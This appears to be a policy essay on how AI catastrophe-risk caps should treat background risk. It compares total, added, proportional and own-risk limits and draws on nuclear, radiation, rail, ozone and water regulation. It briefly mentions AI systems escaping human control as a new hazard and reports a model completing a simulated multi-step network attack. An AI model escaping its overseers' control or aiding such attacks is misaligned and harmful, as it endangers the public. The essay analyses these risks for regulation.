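Under a total cap, a developer gains from understating the background risk. If the true background is 0.95%, a system whose own risk is 0.3% fails. If the developer can persuade the regulator that the background is only 0.6%, the limit on the system's own risk rises to about 0.4% and the system passes. Overstating the background helps anyone who wants to keep a product off the market, including a competitor that already has a licence.

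A total cap also gives developers a reason to reduce the actual background risk. A company could increase the allowance for its own product by sharing a safeguard with a rival or paying for better disease surveillance. But the cap favours the first developer to release. If the background is 0.2%, that developer can use the whole 0.80% allowance, bringing total risk to 1% and leaving nothing for anyone else. A company that expects competition therefore has a reason to release early and little reason to leave any of the allowance unused. Once the background alone exceeds the limit, a developer can't comply by improving its own safeguards.

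A developer can meet an added-risk cap whatever the background risk, but the cap doesn't stop total risk from rising. In the table, total risk rises from 0.30% to 2.10% while the developer complies with the cap and reports an added risk of 0.1 percentage points each time.

Under independence, misstating the background risk barely affects an added-risk cap. With a cap of 0.1 points, claiming a background of 3% when the truth is 2% raises the developer's permitted own risk from 0.102% to 0.103%. Misstatement matters far more when assessors estimate total risk directly, once with the model and once without it. Suppose total risk is 2.1% with a new model and would be 1.8% without it, so the model adds 0.3 points and fails. If the developer convinces the regulator that attackers would find nearly as much help elsewhere, and that the risk without the model would be 2.05%, the model adds only 0.05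 points and passes. The developer therefore gains by exaggerating the danger of other companies' products, and a competitor that wants the model blocked gains by understating it.

A proportional cap creates the most direct incentive to overstate the background risk *b*, because the allowed increase is a multiple of *b*. A developer that doubles the estimate of *b* doubles the increase it may cause. The industry would also have less incentive to make the world safer, since a lower background would tighten every limit. The allowance compounds if each release becomes part of the background for the next. If ten releases each add 10% to the latest total, the risk rises from 2% to 2% × 1.1¹⁰, or about 5.2%, compared with 3% under the earlier rule of 0.1 percentage points per release.

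An own-risk cap doesn't use the background risk, so nobody gains by misstating it. A developer can gain by attributing its own risk to others, for instance by arguing that an attacker who used several models depended on another developer's model. An own-risk cap therefore relies heavily on the rule for attributing harm to one source among several.

### Requiring the best safeguards

A duty to use the best safeguards also avoids the problem of background risk. Koessler and colleagues list two versions that other industries use. One requires the "best available technology". The other requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which usually means a company must keep reducing risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

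In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) compare a duty of this kind with a "risk budget". Under a risk budget, the developer estimates how much each possible safeguard would reduce the risk and what it would cost, then chooses any combination that brings the risk down to a level society accepts. They think this would let developers use what they know about their own systems and reward them for inventing cheaper or better safeguards. Under a duty, a regulator requires particular safeguards regardless of cost. They think this could be preferable while the science of safeguards is immature, or if regulators don't trust companies to balance cost against risk. Protecting model weights from theft is one of their examples of a measure that might be worth requiring at any price.

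A developer can meet such a duty however high the background is, and no one has to estimate *b*. But the duty doesn't limit the developer's own risk. The system described earlier would comply, even though known safeguards could cut its own risk only from 3% to 2.5%. A developer that invents a better safeguard may also have to install it at its own expense, which weakens the incentive to look for one. Caputo and colleagues accept that if attackers can remove or get around safeguards, an extremely capable system may remain unacceptable whatever its developer does, and they write that it should then stay off the market. To apply that principle, someone has to decide how much remaining risk is too much, which amounts to adding an own-risk cap to the duty.

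### Harms that AI worsens and harms that AI creates

In 2024 Koessler and colleagues proposed choosing between a numerical limit on total risk and one on the increase AI causes according to whether the harm can happen without AI. If AI makes an existing danger worse, as with cyberattacks, they think limiting the increase will usually be preferable. For new dangers, such as AI systems that escape human control, they imply that the limit should apply to total risk.

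One good reason to limit the increase in an existing danger is that a cap on total risk set below the background level would ban even a harmless product. Limiting the increase also lets a developer take credit for harm that its system prevents. Suppose a model lowers the background risk from 2% to 1.6% by helping security teams, while attackers who misuse it contribute an own risk of 0.3%. Total risk is then about 1.9%, down from 2%, so the model meets a 0.1% cap on added risk but fails a 0.1% cap on own risk. Some established industries reason in the same way. Ziosi and colleagues describe a principle called "globally at least equivalent", under which a risk can be acceptable if equal or greater reductions have occurred elsewhere. However, a developer has a strong incentive to exaggerate the protection its product gives, and Caputo and colleagues expect the benefits of AI to be even harder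 to measure than the risks.

For dangers that AI creates, the first developer faces the same limit whether the target covers total risk, added risk or its own risk. Murray and colleagues pointed out that loss of control has no baseline risk without AI. With *b* at zero, all three quantities equal *d*, while a proportional cap permits no risk. The three quantities differ once there are more developers, because each developer's background risk then includes the risk from its rivals. In the earlier example of ten developers, none could meet a total cap of 1% alone. Limiting total risk makes sense for these harms, but the limit applies to the whole industry, and no single company can be sure of meeting it.

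Koessler and colleagues also argue that any limit on the increase should be an absolute amount, not a percentage, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Heart attacks kill millions of people a year, while sharks usually kill around ten or fewer, so a 5% rise would mean hundreds of thousands more deaths from heart attacks but less than one more from sharks.

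For cybercrime, the amount of harm a target allows depends heavily on which risk it limits. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They compare the harm that AI would add with a benchmark of $1 billion, taken from the definitions of catastrophic risk in Californian and New York law. A $1 billion cap on total harm would be impossible to meet, because existing cybercrime already causes about 500 times that much. Applying the same cap only to added harm would allow an increase of about 0.2%, while a cap of 10% on the proportional increase would allow about $50 billion more damage every year.

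Their central estimates are for a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in six of ten attempts. They calculate that to stay below $1 billion, the developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what they would have if anyone could use the model over the internet. This implies that unrestricted public access would add about $67 billion a year. Under the 10% cap, the developer would only have to cut effective access to about three quarters of the public level. The inputs are the researchers' provisional judgements, and they note that the $1 billion in Californian law refers to a single incident, whereas their figures are annual totals. But the two caps are so far apart that the choice between them would still matter if the estimate were wrong by a factor of ten.

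Their calculation also gives a case in which a developer could gain from understating the background. They model AI as increasing the number of attacks and, for some kinds of attacker, the success rate, so the harm it adds grows in proportion to existing crime. The added harm would be about $13 billion if that background were $100 billion, and about $133 billion if it were $1 trillion. A developer under a fixed dollar limit would therefore want the background to look small. In the earlier example, where attackers could replace the new model with another, the developer wanted it to look large. A regulator has to know whether AI mainly multiplies existing attacks or replaces other tools before it can tell in which direction a developer's estimate is likely to be biased.

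### Counting competitors, and later objections

Koessler and colleagues had doubts about their preference for limiting added risk. They were unsure whether the baseline should include current AI systems and, if so, whether a company's own earlier models should count or only its competitors' models. They were also unsure whether to include models that competitors are expected to release. If those models counted, each company might behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to.

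For example, two companies are each preparing a model that would raise total risk from 2% to 2.5%. Attackers need only one of the models, so the second to be released would add no risk. Each company expects the other to release, counts the other's model in its baseline, and concludes that its own adds nothing. Both release, and each forecast proves correct, but total risk rises by 0.5 percentage points. If both had left expected releases out of the baseline, each would have found that its model added 0.5 points, and both would have exceeded a cap of 0.1 points. Koessler and colleagues ask for a clear definition of the baseline but don't settle whether expected releases belong in it. It seems safer to leave them out, because a company can easily skew a forecast of what others will do, and the forecast can help bring about the release it predicts.

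Later critics have focused on the use of existing models as the baseline. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, argue that as more models appear each year, this baseline could easily make the overall risk from AI grow exponentially. They call this a "slippery slope" and consider it especially bad policy for open-weight models. At a minimum, they still want developers to identify substantial increases in risk, but they also want comparisons with what people can do without AI.

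Risk would not grow exponentially under a fixed limit of 0.1 points, but it would if each release were allowed to add a fixed percentage of the latest total, or if assessors judged what counts as "substantial" relative to the risk they were already used to. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes something close to the second possibility. It warns that comparing new models with earlier AI can lead people to treat growing potential for harm as acceptable progress, so that intolerable risks gradually seem normal.

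A fixed baseline would answer only part of this criticism (see the previous section). The open problems that Ziosi and colleagues listed in 2026 still included how to describe risk in a way that both allows comparison between developers and shows how risk accumulates across all of them.

### A cap for each developer and a total for government

One option is to set two targets. Each developer would have a cap on its own contribution, and government would be responsible for keeping total risk below a second, higher limit. Caputo and colleagues don't propose this exact arrangement, but they support the reasoning behind it. They observe that society accepts risk from all companies collectively, and argue that governments and public deliberation should decide how much to accept. Raman and colleagues suggest a similar division for harms that build up across society, in which regulators set acceptable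 levels of harm and developers keep their models within them.

Suppose that hazards unrelated to AI contribute 0.2% a year, each developer may add up to 0.1%, and government aims to keep total risk at or below 1%. If the risks are independent and every developer is at its cap, total risk with *N* developers is 1 − 0.998 × 0.999ᴺ. Eight developers bring it to just under 1%, and a ninth brings it to about 1.09%. None of the nine has broken its own cap, but government now knows that it must act. It could refuse the ninth licence, lower every developer's cap from 0.1% to about 0.089%, or reduce the hazards unrelated to AI from 0.2% to about 0.10%. With only the caps on added risk, government would have had no signal that total risk was too high, and if each developer had instead been held to the 1% total, all nine would have been in breach.

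The developers' half of the pair should probably be an own-risk cap. Total risk cannot exceed the background risk unrelated to AI plus the sum of the developers' own risks, even if those risks depend on one another. This holds as long as each developer counts every route to the harm that passes through its system, including routes that also use a rival's model. Government can therefore add these figures to get a ceiling on total risk. Added-risk figures provide no such ceiling. In the example of the two open-weight models, they add up to zero even though the terrorist group still has a 2% chance of success.

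However, the ceiling can be much higher than the true total risk. If eight companies' models are close substitutes, a ninth may barely change the total, and refusing it a licence would deny people a useful product for almost no gain in safety. Estimates of added risk would help government judge what refusing the ninth licence would achieve, but they would not excuse any developer from its own cap.

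The arrangement also has to define what counts as one developer. If each company's own risk may be up to 0.1%, a company can double its allowance by splitting in two. If the cap applies to each model, a company can raise its total allowance by releasing more models. Koessler and colleagues argue that the fewer scenarios a limit covers, the lower it should be. They cite American rules for rocket launches, which once set separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic release and blast, and later replaced them with one limit of 100 in a million for all three. Regulators set the single limit higher because it covered more, so the total hardly changed from the earlier 90 in a million. A cap on AI developers would need a similar adjustment, and would have to cover all of a company's models and subsidiaries together.

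A government can't control some foreign developers or any published weights, so it might have to compensate by tightening the caps on the companies it does regulate. Existing law gives it few ways to do this. Anterola and colleagues note that California's SB 53 penalises a developer for failing to follow its own framework, but not for missing a standard that all developers share. A government that sets itself a target may also face no penalty except embarrassment if it misses.

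The pairing also gives less guidance when the background risk is high. If hazards unrelated to AI already exceed government's limit, government must reduce them to meet the total cap, but no allowance remains to divide among developers. The developers' cap then has to be set on some other basis.

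## How nuclear, rail, air and water rules treat background risk

Regulators of reactors, railways, air and water have dealt with background risk for decades. People who live near a nuclear plant already risk dying in a car crash or of cancer, everyone is exposed to natural radiation, and wind carries smog across borders. Nuclear and rail rules mostly limit the risk a new source adds. The American ozone standard limits the total amount in the air, though the law excuses some places that exceed it. Water rules limit total pollution and divide the allowed amount among the sources, including natural ones.

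### Reactor safety goals

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, issued its safety goals in 1986. The work had begun after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, when a presidential commission told the agency to explain more clearly how safe a reactor had to be. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in August 2025, sets out two goals in words. A plant should add no significant risk to any individual's life and health, and its risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of competing ways to generate electricity. Two numerical objectives support them:

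- For an average person within a mile of the plant's boundary, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

Both of the NRC's safety goals cap the risk from a reactor at 0.1% of the background risk. An industry method for advanced reactors, which the NRC endorsed in 2020, converts these caps into annual limits of 1 in 2 million for prompt death and 1 in 500,000 for cancer. Dividing by 0.1% gives background risks of 1 in 2,000 for accidents and 1 in 500 for cancer. The cancer limit is four times as loose because cancer kills more people than accidents do. If deaths from road and other accidents halved, a strict reading of the percentage would also halve the prompt-death limit, although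 no reactor had changed. Operators cannot loosen their limits by exaggerating the background risk, because governments publish the death statistics.

The second qualitative goal uses a different baseline, the power station that would run in the reactor's place. The NRC's independent advisory committee had estimated in 1980 that pollution from a coal plant kills between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours generated. For nuclear power, it proposed a ceiling of 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same output, with a goal of fewer than two. The Commission left this comparison out of its numerical objectives.

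The NRC's own documents show that its numerical safety goals are not legal requirements, though AI policy writers sometimes describe them that way. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* (Behrens and Özcan), for example, says the agency requires operators to show that the chance of core damage stays below 1 in 10,000 a year and that of a large radioactive release below 1 in a million. The NRC's policy statement says the goals are not meant to be the sole basis for licensing decisions, and in 1990 the Commission decided that risk estimates were too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2001), a paper by the agency's top staff official, says the policy "was not a regulation", although it influenced the guidelines for deciding when existing plants need upgrades.

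An operator gets its licence by following detailed engineering rules, and the NRC uses the goals to judge whether those rules are strict enough. The goals therefore guide the regulator more than the operator. The advisory committee had pressed for this arrangement, arguing that the regulations should be judged by whether the plants built under them met the goals as a group.

The objectives were also hard to use, because nobody can count the deaths from an accident that hasn't happened. The 1986 policy suggested a simpler stand-in, a less than 1 in a million chance per year of a "large release". According to the NRC history, staff tried to define that term and had concluded by 1993 that any definition, combined with that frequency, would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives it was supposed to represent. The Commission ended the work that June. Staff used two other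 stand-ins: a core-damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year, and a 1 in 10 chance that the containment building fails if the core is damaged. Multiplied together, these allow a release once in 100,000 reactor-years, ten times as often as the abandoned figure. AI capability thresholds are also stand-ins for risk, and a developer that sets one without working out what level of risk it corresponds to could be wrong by a similar factor or more.

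These limits also apply to each reactor separately, so they don't cap the total risk across reactors. If a country had 100 independent reactors, each with a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of core damage, the chance of at least one such accident would be about 1% a year.

The goals cover deaths but not contaminated land, which was a major consequence of the Chernobyl accident in 1986. NRC staff raised this omission in 1997 and 2000, and the Commission rejected a revised policy in 2001. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the Commission chose to update its guidance on costs and benefits rather than set a new goal for economic harm. The objectives are also annual averages. NRC staff (1998) pointed out that risk can be much higher for short periods, such as some stages of a reactor shutdown, and suggested that these periods might need their own limit.

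The policy's most important omission for AI is deliberate attack. The 1983 trial version excluded sabotage and the theft of nuclear material because there was "no basis for measuring risk in these cases". The Commission promised to keep such risks very low by other means. Most of the catastrophes in AI developers' frameworks involve deliberate misuse, so the best-known numerical precedent excludes the kind of risk developers most need to estimate.

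### Radiation doses

The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) recommends dose limits that most countries have written into law. Its 2007 recommendations limit a member of the public to 1 millisievert a year from "planned" exposures, which come from sources that someone deliberately introduced and operates, such as a nuclear plant. The millisievert is a unit of radiation dose weighted by the harm it does. People receive about 2.4 millisieverts a year on average from rocks, radon gas, food and cosmic rays, so closing every nuclear plant would not bring the total down to 1 millisievert. A limit on the total would therefore have the same flaw as a 1% target set against a 2% background. The ICRP avoids this by excluding natural background from the limit, along with doses that patients receive in medical treatment.

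The limit covers all planned sources together, so the ICRP also recommends a lower "constraint" on each one. For radioactive waste disposal, it suggests 0.3 millisieverts a year. A person exposed to three sources at that level would receive 0.9 millisieverts a year and stay within the limit.

Natural radiation has a separate target, and different people are responsible for it. For exposures that already exist when someone decides to control them, the ICRP recommends "reference levels", usually between 1 and 20 millisieverts a year, which are guides to where to act first rather than strict limits. For radon, which seeps from the ground into houses, the ICRP advised in 2014 that governments choose a level between 100 and 300 becquerels per cubic metre of air. Governments and householders are responsible for dealing with radon. A nearby nuclear operator does not pay for that work or get a larger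 allowance because of the radon.

Fukushima showed the weakness of treating planned and existing exposures separately. In April 2011 Japan's education ministry adopted 20 millisieverts a year as its guide for deciding whether children could use school grounds. That was consistent with the ICRP's advice for the aftermath of an accident, but 20 times the limit for planned exposures. Parents protested and a government adviser resigned, and in May the ministry said it would aim for 1 millisievert at schools. Before the accident, the plant's operator had to keep public doses under the planned limit. Afterwards, the authorities had to manage radiation from the same plant as an existing exposure, under a much looser standard. An open-weight AI model creates a similar problem once its developer can no longer recall it.

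The ICRP asks operators to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable, even below its limits. The United States may be moving away from this duty. *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed in July to remove the phrase "as low as reasonably achievable" from its radiation rules while leaving the dose limits unchanged. An operator at 0.5 millisieverts would then have the same limit as before but less reason to go lower.

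### Two European rail principles

A European railway standard, EN 50126, described two ways to set a tolerable level of risk in its 1999 edition. The German one is minimum endogenous mortality, or MEM. It starts from the death rate of children aged 5 to 15, the lowest of any age group, and puts this at 2 in 10,000 a year. The word "endogenous" suggests natural causes, but the standard leaves out illness and birth defects and counts deaths connected with technology, such as those from transport, machines and sport. It then assumes that a person uses about 20 technical systems and gives each an equal share:

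0.0002 ÷ 20 = 0.00001, or 1 death per 100,000 people a year

A new railway may therefore add at most 5% to the lowest death rate. It is not responsible for the other 19 systems, but nobody checks whether there are 19 or whether they stay within their shares. The starting figure is also out of date. In much of western Europe, the death rate at these ages is now below 1 in 10,000, even with illness included. Using 1 in 10,000 would halve the railway's allowance, so keeping the old figure lets a new railway add more than 5% to the current rate.

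France's GAMAB principle, from the French for "globally at least as good", requires a new transport system to be at least as safe overall as a comparable existing one. This allows trade-offs, so a driverless train may have more door accidents if a large enough drop in collisions makes up for them. The baseline usually becomes stricter over time, because each system that is safer than the one before raises the standard for the next. The AI baselines described earlier can become looser, because they compare a release with a world that previous releases have already made more dangerous.

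GAMAB, the rail principle that a new system must be at least as safe overall as a comparable existing one, works best when the new system replaces the old one. If engineers build a second line as safe as the first and keep both open, each line meets the rule but expected deaths roughly double. The same happens if a replacement is equally safe per journey but carries twice as many passengers. A new AI model often runs alongside older ones and reaches more users, so requiring each model to be at least as safe as the last would not hold total risk steady. GAMAB also needs a comparable system as a baseline, and the first AI system with a given dangerous capability has no such baseline.

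### The ozone standard and its exceptions

American rules limit the total ground-level ozone that monitors measure, wherever it came from. Ozone forms when sunlight acts on fumes from cars, power plants and solvents, and it damages the lungs. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets a national standard, and states have to plan how to meet it. Since 2015 the limit has been 0.070 parts per million. To check a monitoring site against the limit, the EPA takes each day's highest eight-hour average, finds the fourth-highest of these for each year, and averages the results over three years.

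Some ozone is beyond any state's control. The EPA defines background ozone as the amount that would exist without man-made emissions inside the United States, so it includes ozone from wildfires and from factories in Mexico. Pollution that blows from California into Arizona is outside Arizona's control but does not count as background, because the federal government can regulate emissions in both states.

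Several states and industry groups sued over the 2015 limit, arguing that background ozone would make some areas fail from the start and that the law could not demand the impossible. They lost in the D.C. Circuit's *Murray Energy Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2019), a decision of the federal appeals court in Washington. The Clean Air Act tells the EPA to set the standard at the level "requisite to protect the public health". Under the challengers' reading, the court reasoned, the EPA would have to raise the standard to an unhealthy level if background ozone in any part of the country was higher than people could safely breathe. It had rejected a similar argument from Houston in 1981. The judges concluded that Congress wanted the EPA to account for background ozone "during enforcement, not when setting standards", and they listed three ways in which the law already does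 so:

- An area may avoid a failing grade if an "exceptional event" caused the high readings. The event must be natural, or a human activity unlikely to recur at that place, and nobody could reasonably have controlled or prevented it.
- The EPA must approve a state's plan if the plan would meet the standard but for emissions from outside the country.
- A rural area can get relief if its own emissions do not contribute significantly to the ozone there and it is not in or next to a metropolitan area.

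The formula is also lenient, because the three worst days of each year don't count. Environmental groups challenged this in the same case, citing data suggesting that 18,000 children would have repeated exposures of concern at or above 0.070 in the worst year and city studied. The court upheld the formula because the law does not require a standard with zero risk.

The EPA applied such an exception to the Phoenix-Mesa area in March 2026 (EPA, 2026). It decided not to move the area from the "Moderate" to the "Serious" class of failure because it found that the area would have met the standard by its August 2024 deadline without international emissions. As a hypothetical example, suppose an area's fourth-highest readings in three successive years were 0.071, 0.072 and 0.073. The average is 0.072, so the area fails. If foreign emissions added 0.003, the average without them would have been 0.069,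 and the area would have passed. Monitors can supply the first average, but the second requires a model, because nobody has measured the air without foreign emissions. Enforcement in such cases therefore depends on an estimate of background, which the EPA could ignore when it set the standard.

Relief also does not protect people from breathing ozone. Before the decision, Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER) and its allies told the EPA in *Comments of Public Interest Groups* (2025) that Phoenix's ozone problem was "chronic and egregious" and that the area had already failed the older 2008 standard. Four groups have since asked a federal appeals court to review the decision, in Earthjustice's *Petition for Review*. Exceptional events are just as contentious. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Regulatory Tracker* lists a lawsuit over the EPA's acceptance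 of one that let Detroit keep its status as meeting the standard. Every successful claim of this kind spares a state some cost, so states have a reason to attribute as much ozone as they can to foreign emissions and fires.

Individual companies face a different test, which depends on whether their area meets the standard. If it does, a large new plant must show that it will not cause or contribute to a breach. If it doesn't, the Clean Air Act requires the plant to arrange cuts elsewhere that exceed its own emissions. For each ton the plant will emit, the required cut is 1.15 tons in a Moderate area and 1.2 tons in a Serious one. New plants can therefore open even where total emissions are over the limit, and each one should reduce the total slightly.

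For some other pollutants, including sulphur dioxide, the Act caps both the total and the increase. In clean areas, pollution must stay within the national limit and can rise only by a fixed "increment" above its level at the time of the first major permit application. This prevents the slow build-up that a moving baseline allows, but the first few plants can use up the whole increment.

### Budgets for rivers and drinking water

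If a river fails its water-quality standard, the Clean Water Act requires the state to work out how much of the pollutant the river can take and still pass. The result is the total maximum daily load, and EPA regulations divide it up:

maximum load = permitted sources + other sources and natural background + safety margin

The permitted sources are mainly factories and sewage works that discharge through pipes. Other sources include fertiliser that rain washes off fields. Suppose a river can take 100 kilograms of phosphorus a day. If 20 come from natural sources and 30 from farms, and the state keeps a margin of 10 for uncertainty about how discharges affect the river, 40 are left for the permit holders. If farmers can cut their share to 20, the regulations let the state raise the permit holders' share to 50.

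Unlike the ICRP's limit, this budget counts the background, and permit holders must adjust to it. A factory has no duty to clean up a farm's pollution, but the more the farm pollutes, the less the factory may discharge.

The method's main weakness is that the state can set an allocation for farms that it cannot enforce. Federal law requires permits for pipes but not for most farm runoff. If the plan assumes 30 kilograms from farms and the true figure is 50, the river receives 110 kilograms in all, which uses up the margin of 10 and exceeds what the river can take by another 10, even though every permit holder complies. The largest of these budgets covers Chesapeake Bay on the east coast. In 2010 the EPA limited the nitrogen reaching the bay from six states and the District of Columbia to 185.9 million pounds a year, about a quarter less than before, with measures to be in place by 2025. The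 states missed the nitrogen target, largely because of farm runoff. The EPA had made a separate allocation of about 16 million pounds for nitrogen that falls from the air directly onto tidal water. It had the power to reduce this source and relied on its own air-pollution rules to do so.

Drinking-water limits use a simpler division. For many chemicals, the EPA estimates a safe daily intake from all sources and reserves a share of it, called the relative source contribution, for water. If the safe intake is 100 micrograms a day, water's share is 20%, and a person drinks two litres a day, the water may contain up to 10 micrograms per litre. The other 80% is for food, air and household products. The resulting concentration is a health goal, and the enforceable limit can be looser if water companies can't feasibly meet the goal.

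The EPA usually keeps the share for water between 20% and 80%, and uses 20% when it has too little data on other sources. The floor matters most when the background is high. If food already supplies 95 micrograms in the example, strict subtraction would leave five for water, but the 20% floor still allows 20, which brings the total to 115, above the safe total of 100. The EPA reasons that when water contributes so little, it makes more sense to reduce the other sources. That is a sensible way to choose which sources to reduce, but it means the water limit no longer ensures that total exposure is safe.

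Water companies are responsible for some natural contaminants. The American limit for arsenic is 10 micrograms per litre at the tap, and companies must meet it even though most arsenic in well water comes from rock. They are able to remove that arsenic, so it does not count as background under the definition used here.

### A risk budget for AI developers

The method for rivers can be tried on AI. The following figures are only an illustration, and they treat small risks as if they simply add up. A government caps the yearly probability of a catastrophe at 1.0%. It estimates the background at 0.4%, counting hazards unrelated to AI and models from developers it can't regulate, and keeps a margin of 0.1%:

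1.0% − 0.4% − 0.1% = 0.5% for regulated developers

With five developers, each developer's own risk may be up to 0.1%. Adding the risks slightly overstates the total. If the risks are independent and every developer uses its full share, addition gives 0.9%, while the exact total is 1 − 0.996 × 0.999⁵, or 0.897%.

| Case | Left for developers | Equal share |
|---|---|---|
| Five developers, background 0.4% | 0.50% | 0.10% |
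| Six developers, background 0.4% | 0.50% | 0.083% |
| Five developers, background 0.65% | 0.25% | 0.05% |
| Five developers, background 0.9% | nothing | nothing |

If a sixth developer enters, each equal share falls to about 0.083%. If the government instead gives the newcomer 0.1% and leaves the other shares unchanged, the total comes to exactly 1.0%, which appears to meet the cap but leaves no margin. If the true background is 0.5%, the total is 1.1%, which is over the cap.

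A rise in background risk to 0.9% has a much worse effect. If the five developers keep their old shares, the total reaches 1.4%. Staying within the budget means cutting all their shares to zero, even though none of them has become less safe. The government could use the margin to give each developer 0.02%, but that would leave no protection against an error in the background estimate when that estimate accounts for most of the total.

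A margin of 0.1% looks small, given that the ransomware estimates described earlier put the number of criminal groups anywhere from 1 to 40. If the government believed only that the background risk lay between 0.2% and 0.8%, with 0.4% as its best guess, it would need a margin of 0.4% to be safe at the upper end. That would leave 0.2% for developers, or 0.04% each. Halving the uncertainty would double this allowance, which would give developers a good reason to pay for better measurement, but also a reason to prefer researchers who find low background risk.

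The budget also needs a rule for risk that moves from a developer's share into the background. Suppose one of the five developers publishes a model's weights, and the model carries a risk of 0.1%. If the government moves this risk into the background, the background rises to 0.5% and each developer's share falls from 0.1% to 0.08%. The publisher can now add another 0.08% to the 0.1% it has already released, while its four rivals have each lost 0.02%. Counting the risk from published weights against the share of the developer that released them, for as long as the weights remain dangerous, removes this advantage.

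### Dividing the budget

Equal shares are easy to explain and don't depend on anyone's past conduct. But they give the same allowance to a company serving a billion people and to one serving a thousand, and a company can get a larger combined allowance by splitting in two. They can also leave part of the budget unused. If one developer needs only 0.02% of its 0.1%, other developers can't use the remaining 0.08%, although the public is safer as a result.

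Allocating by historical share favours existing operators. Under the American acid-rain programme, created by Congress in 1990, existing power plants received most of their sulphur dioxide allowances free. The number was based mainly on the fuel each plant had burned in 1985–87, multiplied by a standard emission rate, so a plant that had emitted more from the same fuel got no extra allowances. Plants built later generally had to buy allowances, and the law set aside a small reserve for sale and auction.

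An AI budget based on past *risk* would lose that protection. A developer whose own risk was 0.3% would get three times the share of one at 0.1%, which would reward weaker safeguards. Companies that expected such a rule would also have reason to delay safety work until the government had measured their risk. Shares based on past use of models would avoid this but would still favour incumbents. Courts may also object to special treatment for companies that have already applied. In the ozone case, the EPA let some companies with pending permit applications show compliance with the older limit of 0.075 ppm, and the D.C. Circuit struck that provision down.

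If developers can trade their shares of the allowed risk, the initial division matters less. Suppose one developer can cut its risk by 0.05 percentage points for $10 million, while the same cut would cost another $50 million. If the second pays the first $30 million to make the cut and pass on its allowance, both are $20 million better off and the total risk stays the same. A new developer can enter by buying shares from existing ones. The government could also require it to obtain cuts larger than the share it receives, as the rule for factories in smoggy areas does. If a sixth developer had to obtain 0.12 points of cuts for a share of 0.1, the developers' combined risk would fall from 0.5% to 0.48%.

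Trading depends on reliable measurement, however. Congress required power plants in the acid-rain programme to fit continuous emissions monitors. An AI developer would be selling the difference between two estimates of its own risk. It could earn money by making the second estimate too low, and the buyer would have no reason to complain. Until outsiders can verify such estimates, equal shares with a small reserve for newcomers seem safer, despite the waste.

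### Where the comparison with AI fails

Most of these regulators can measure the background, or at least the total, with ozone monitors, radiation meters, water samples and death registers. They still argue about causes, as the Phoenix case shows, but nobody disputes that the ozone was there. For an AI catastrophe that has never happened, both the background and the total have to be estimated. Reactor accidents are the closest comparison, and the NRC declined to use its estimates of their risk as licensing standards, even though it had decades of operating experience and reactors are far better understood than AI systems.

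The harms in these examples also add up, whereas AI risks may not. A kilogram of phosphorus has much the same effect on a river whichever pipe it came from, and removing it leaves a kilogram less. With interchangeable AI models like those described earlier, a regulator could cut one developer's share of the risk from 0.1% to zero without reducing the total.

Finally, the background in the older cases depends little on the regulated company. A nearby reactor does not change radon levels, and factory permits in Detroit do not affect wildfires in Canada. AI developers, however, respond to one another. If one releases a powerful model, its rivals may hurry to match it, and the risk from their models becomes part of the first company's background. Limiting one company can also raise the background. Suppose a regulator cuts a company's share of the risk from 0.1% to 0.05%, and its customers move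 to a foreign developer with weaker safeguards. If that adds 0.08 percentage points to the background, the stricter limit has increased the total risk by 0.03 points. An AI regulator would therefore have to predict how the background will respond before dividing the risk budget, whereas a river authority can treat the background as fixed.

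## Deciding how strict to be when background risk is high

A developer whose model would add 0.1 percentage points to a 2% annual background risk of catastrophe can argue that so small an addition hardly matters. Its critics can reply that a world already facing that much risk shouldn't take on any more. Both sides base the strictness of the developer's target on the background risk, but they draw opposite conclusions. They disagree partly about arithmetic, because the good a safeguard does has to be calculated for each level of background risk. They also disagree because people react differently to large and small risks, often in ways that depart from the arithmetic.

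### How much a safeguard reduces total risk

Suppose the sources are independent and in any year the catastrophe either happens or doesn't. If *b* is the background risk and *d* is the developer's own risk, total risk is *b* + *d*(1 − *b*), so cutting the developer's risk by one percentage point lowers total risk by 1 − *b* points. That is 0.99 points when background risk is 1%, 0.98 at 2% and 0.5 at 50%. The rest of the cut has no effect because it applies to years in which the background sources would have caused the catastrophe anyway.

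High background risk is a reason to demand less of the developer, since a safeguard saves no one if the catastrophe happens anyway, but it is a weak reason unless the background risk is enormous. Suppose the catastrophe would kill 10 million people and a safeguard cuts the developer's risk by 0.1 percentage points a year. The safeguard prevents 9,900 expected deaths a year if the background risk is 1%, and 5,000 if it is 50%. It would have to be very expensive to be worth having in the first case but not in the second.

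A high background risk is a better reason for government to reduce the background risk. By the same formula, cutting *b* by one point lowers total risk by 1 − *d* points. With a background of 50% and an own risk of 0.5%, that is 0.995 points, about twice what the same cut in the developer's risk would achieve. If both cuts cost the same, government should start with the background. The developer usually can't make that cut, though, so it has no better use for its safety effort than reducing its own risk.

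Many harms are not all-or-nothing. If bad medical advice from one company's chatbot kills 100 people a year, fixing the chatbot saves about 100 lives a year, whether other causes kill 1,000 people or 100,000. Deaths from the chatbot add to deaths from other causes, so the level of background risk doesn't change how much the fix helps.

High background risk can even strengthen the case for safeguards. If other sources of harm have already filled the hospitals, each additional patient is more likely to die. Cybercrime may work similarly. In the calculation by Anterola and colleagues described earlier, the damage that AI adds is proportional to existing crime, so a safeguard that halves the added damage is worth ten times as much if existing crime costs ten times as much.

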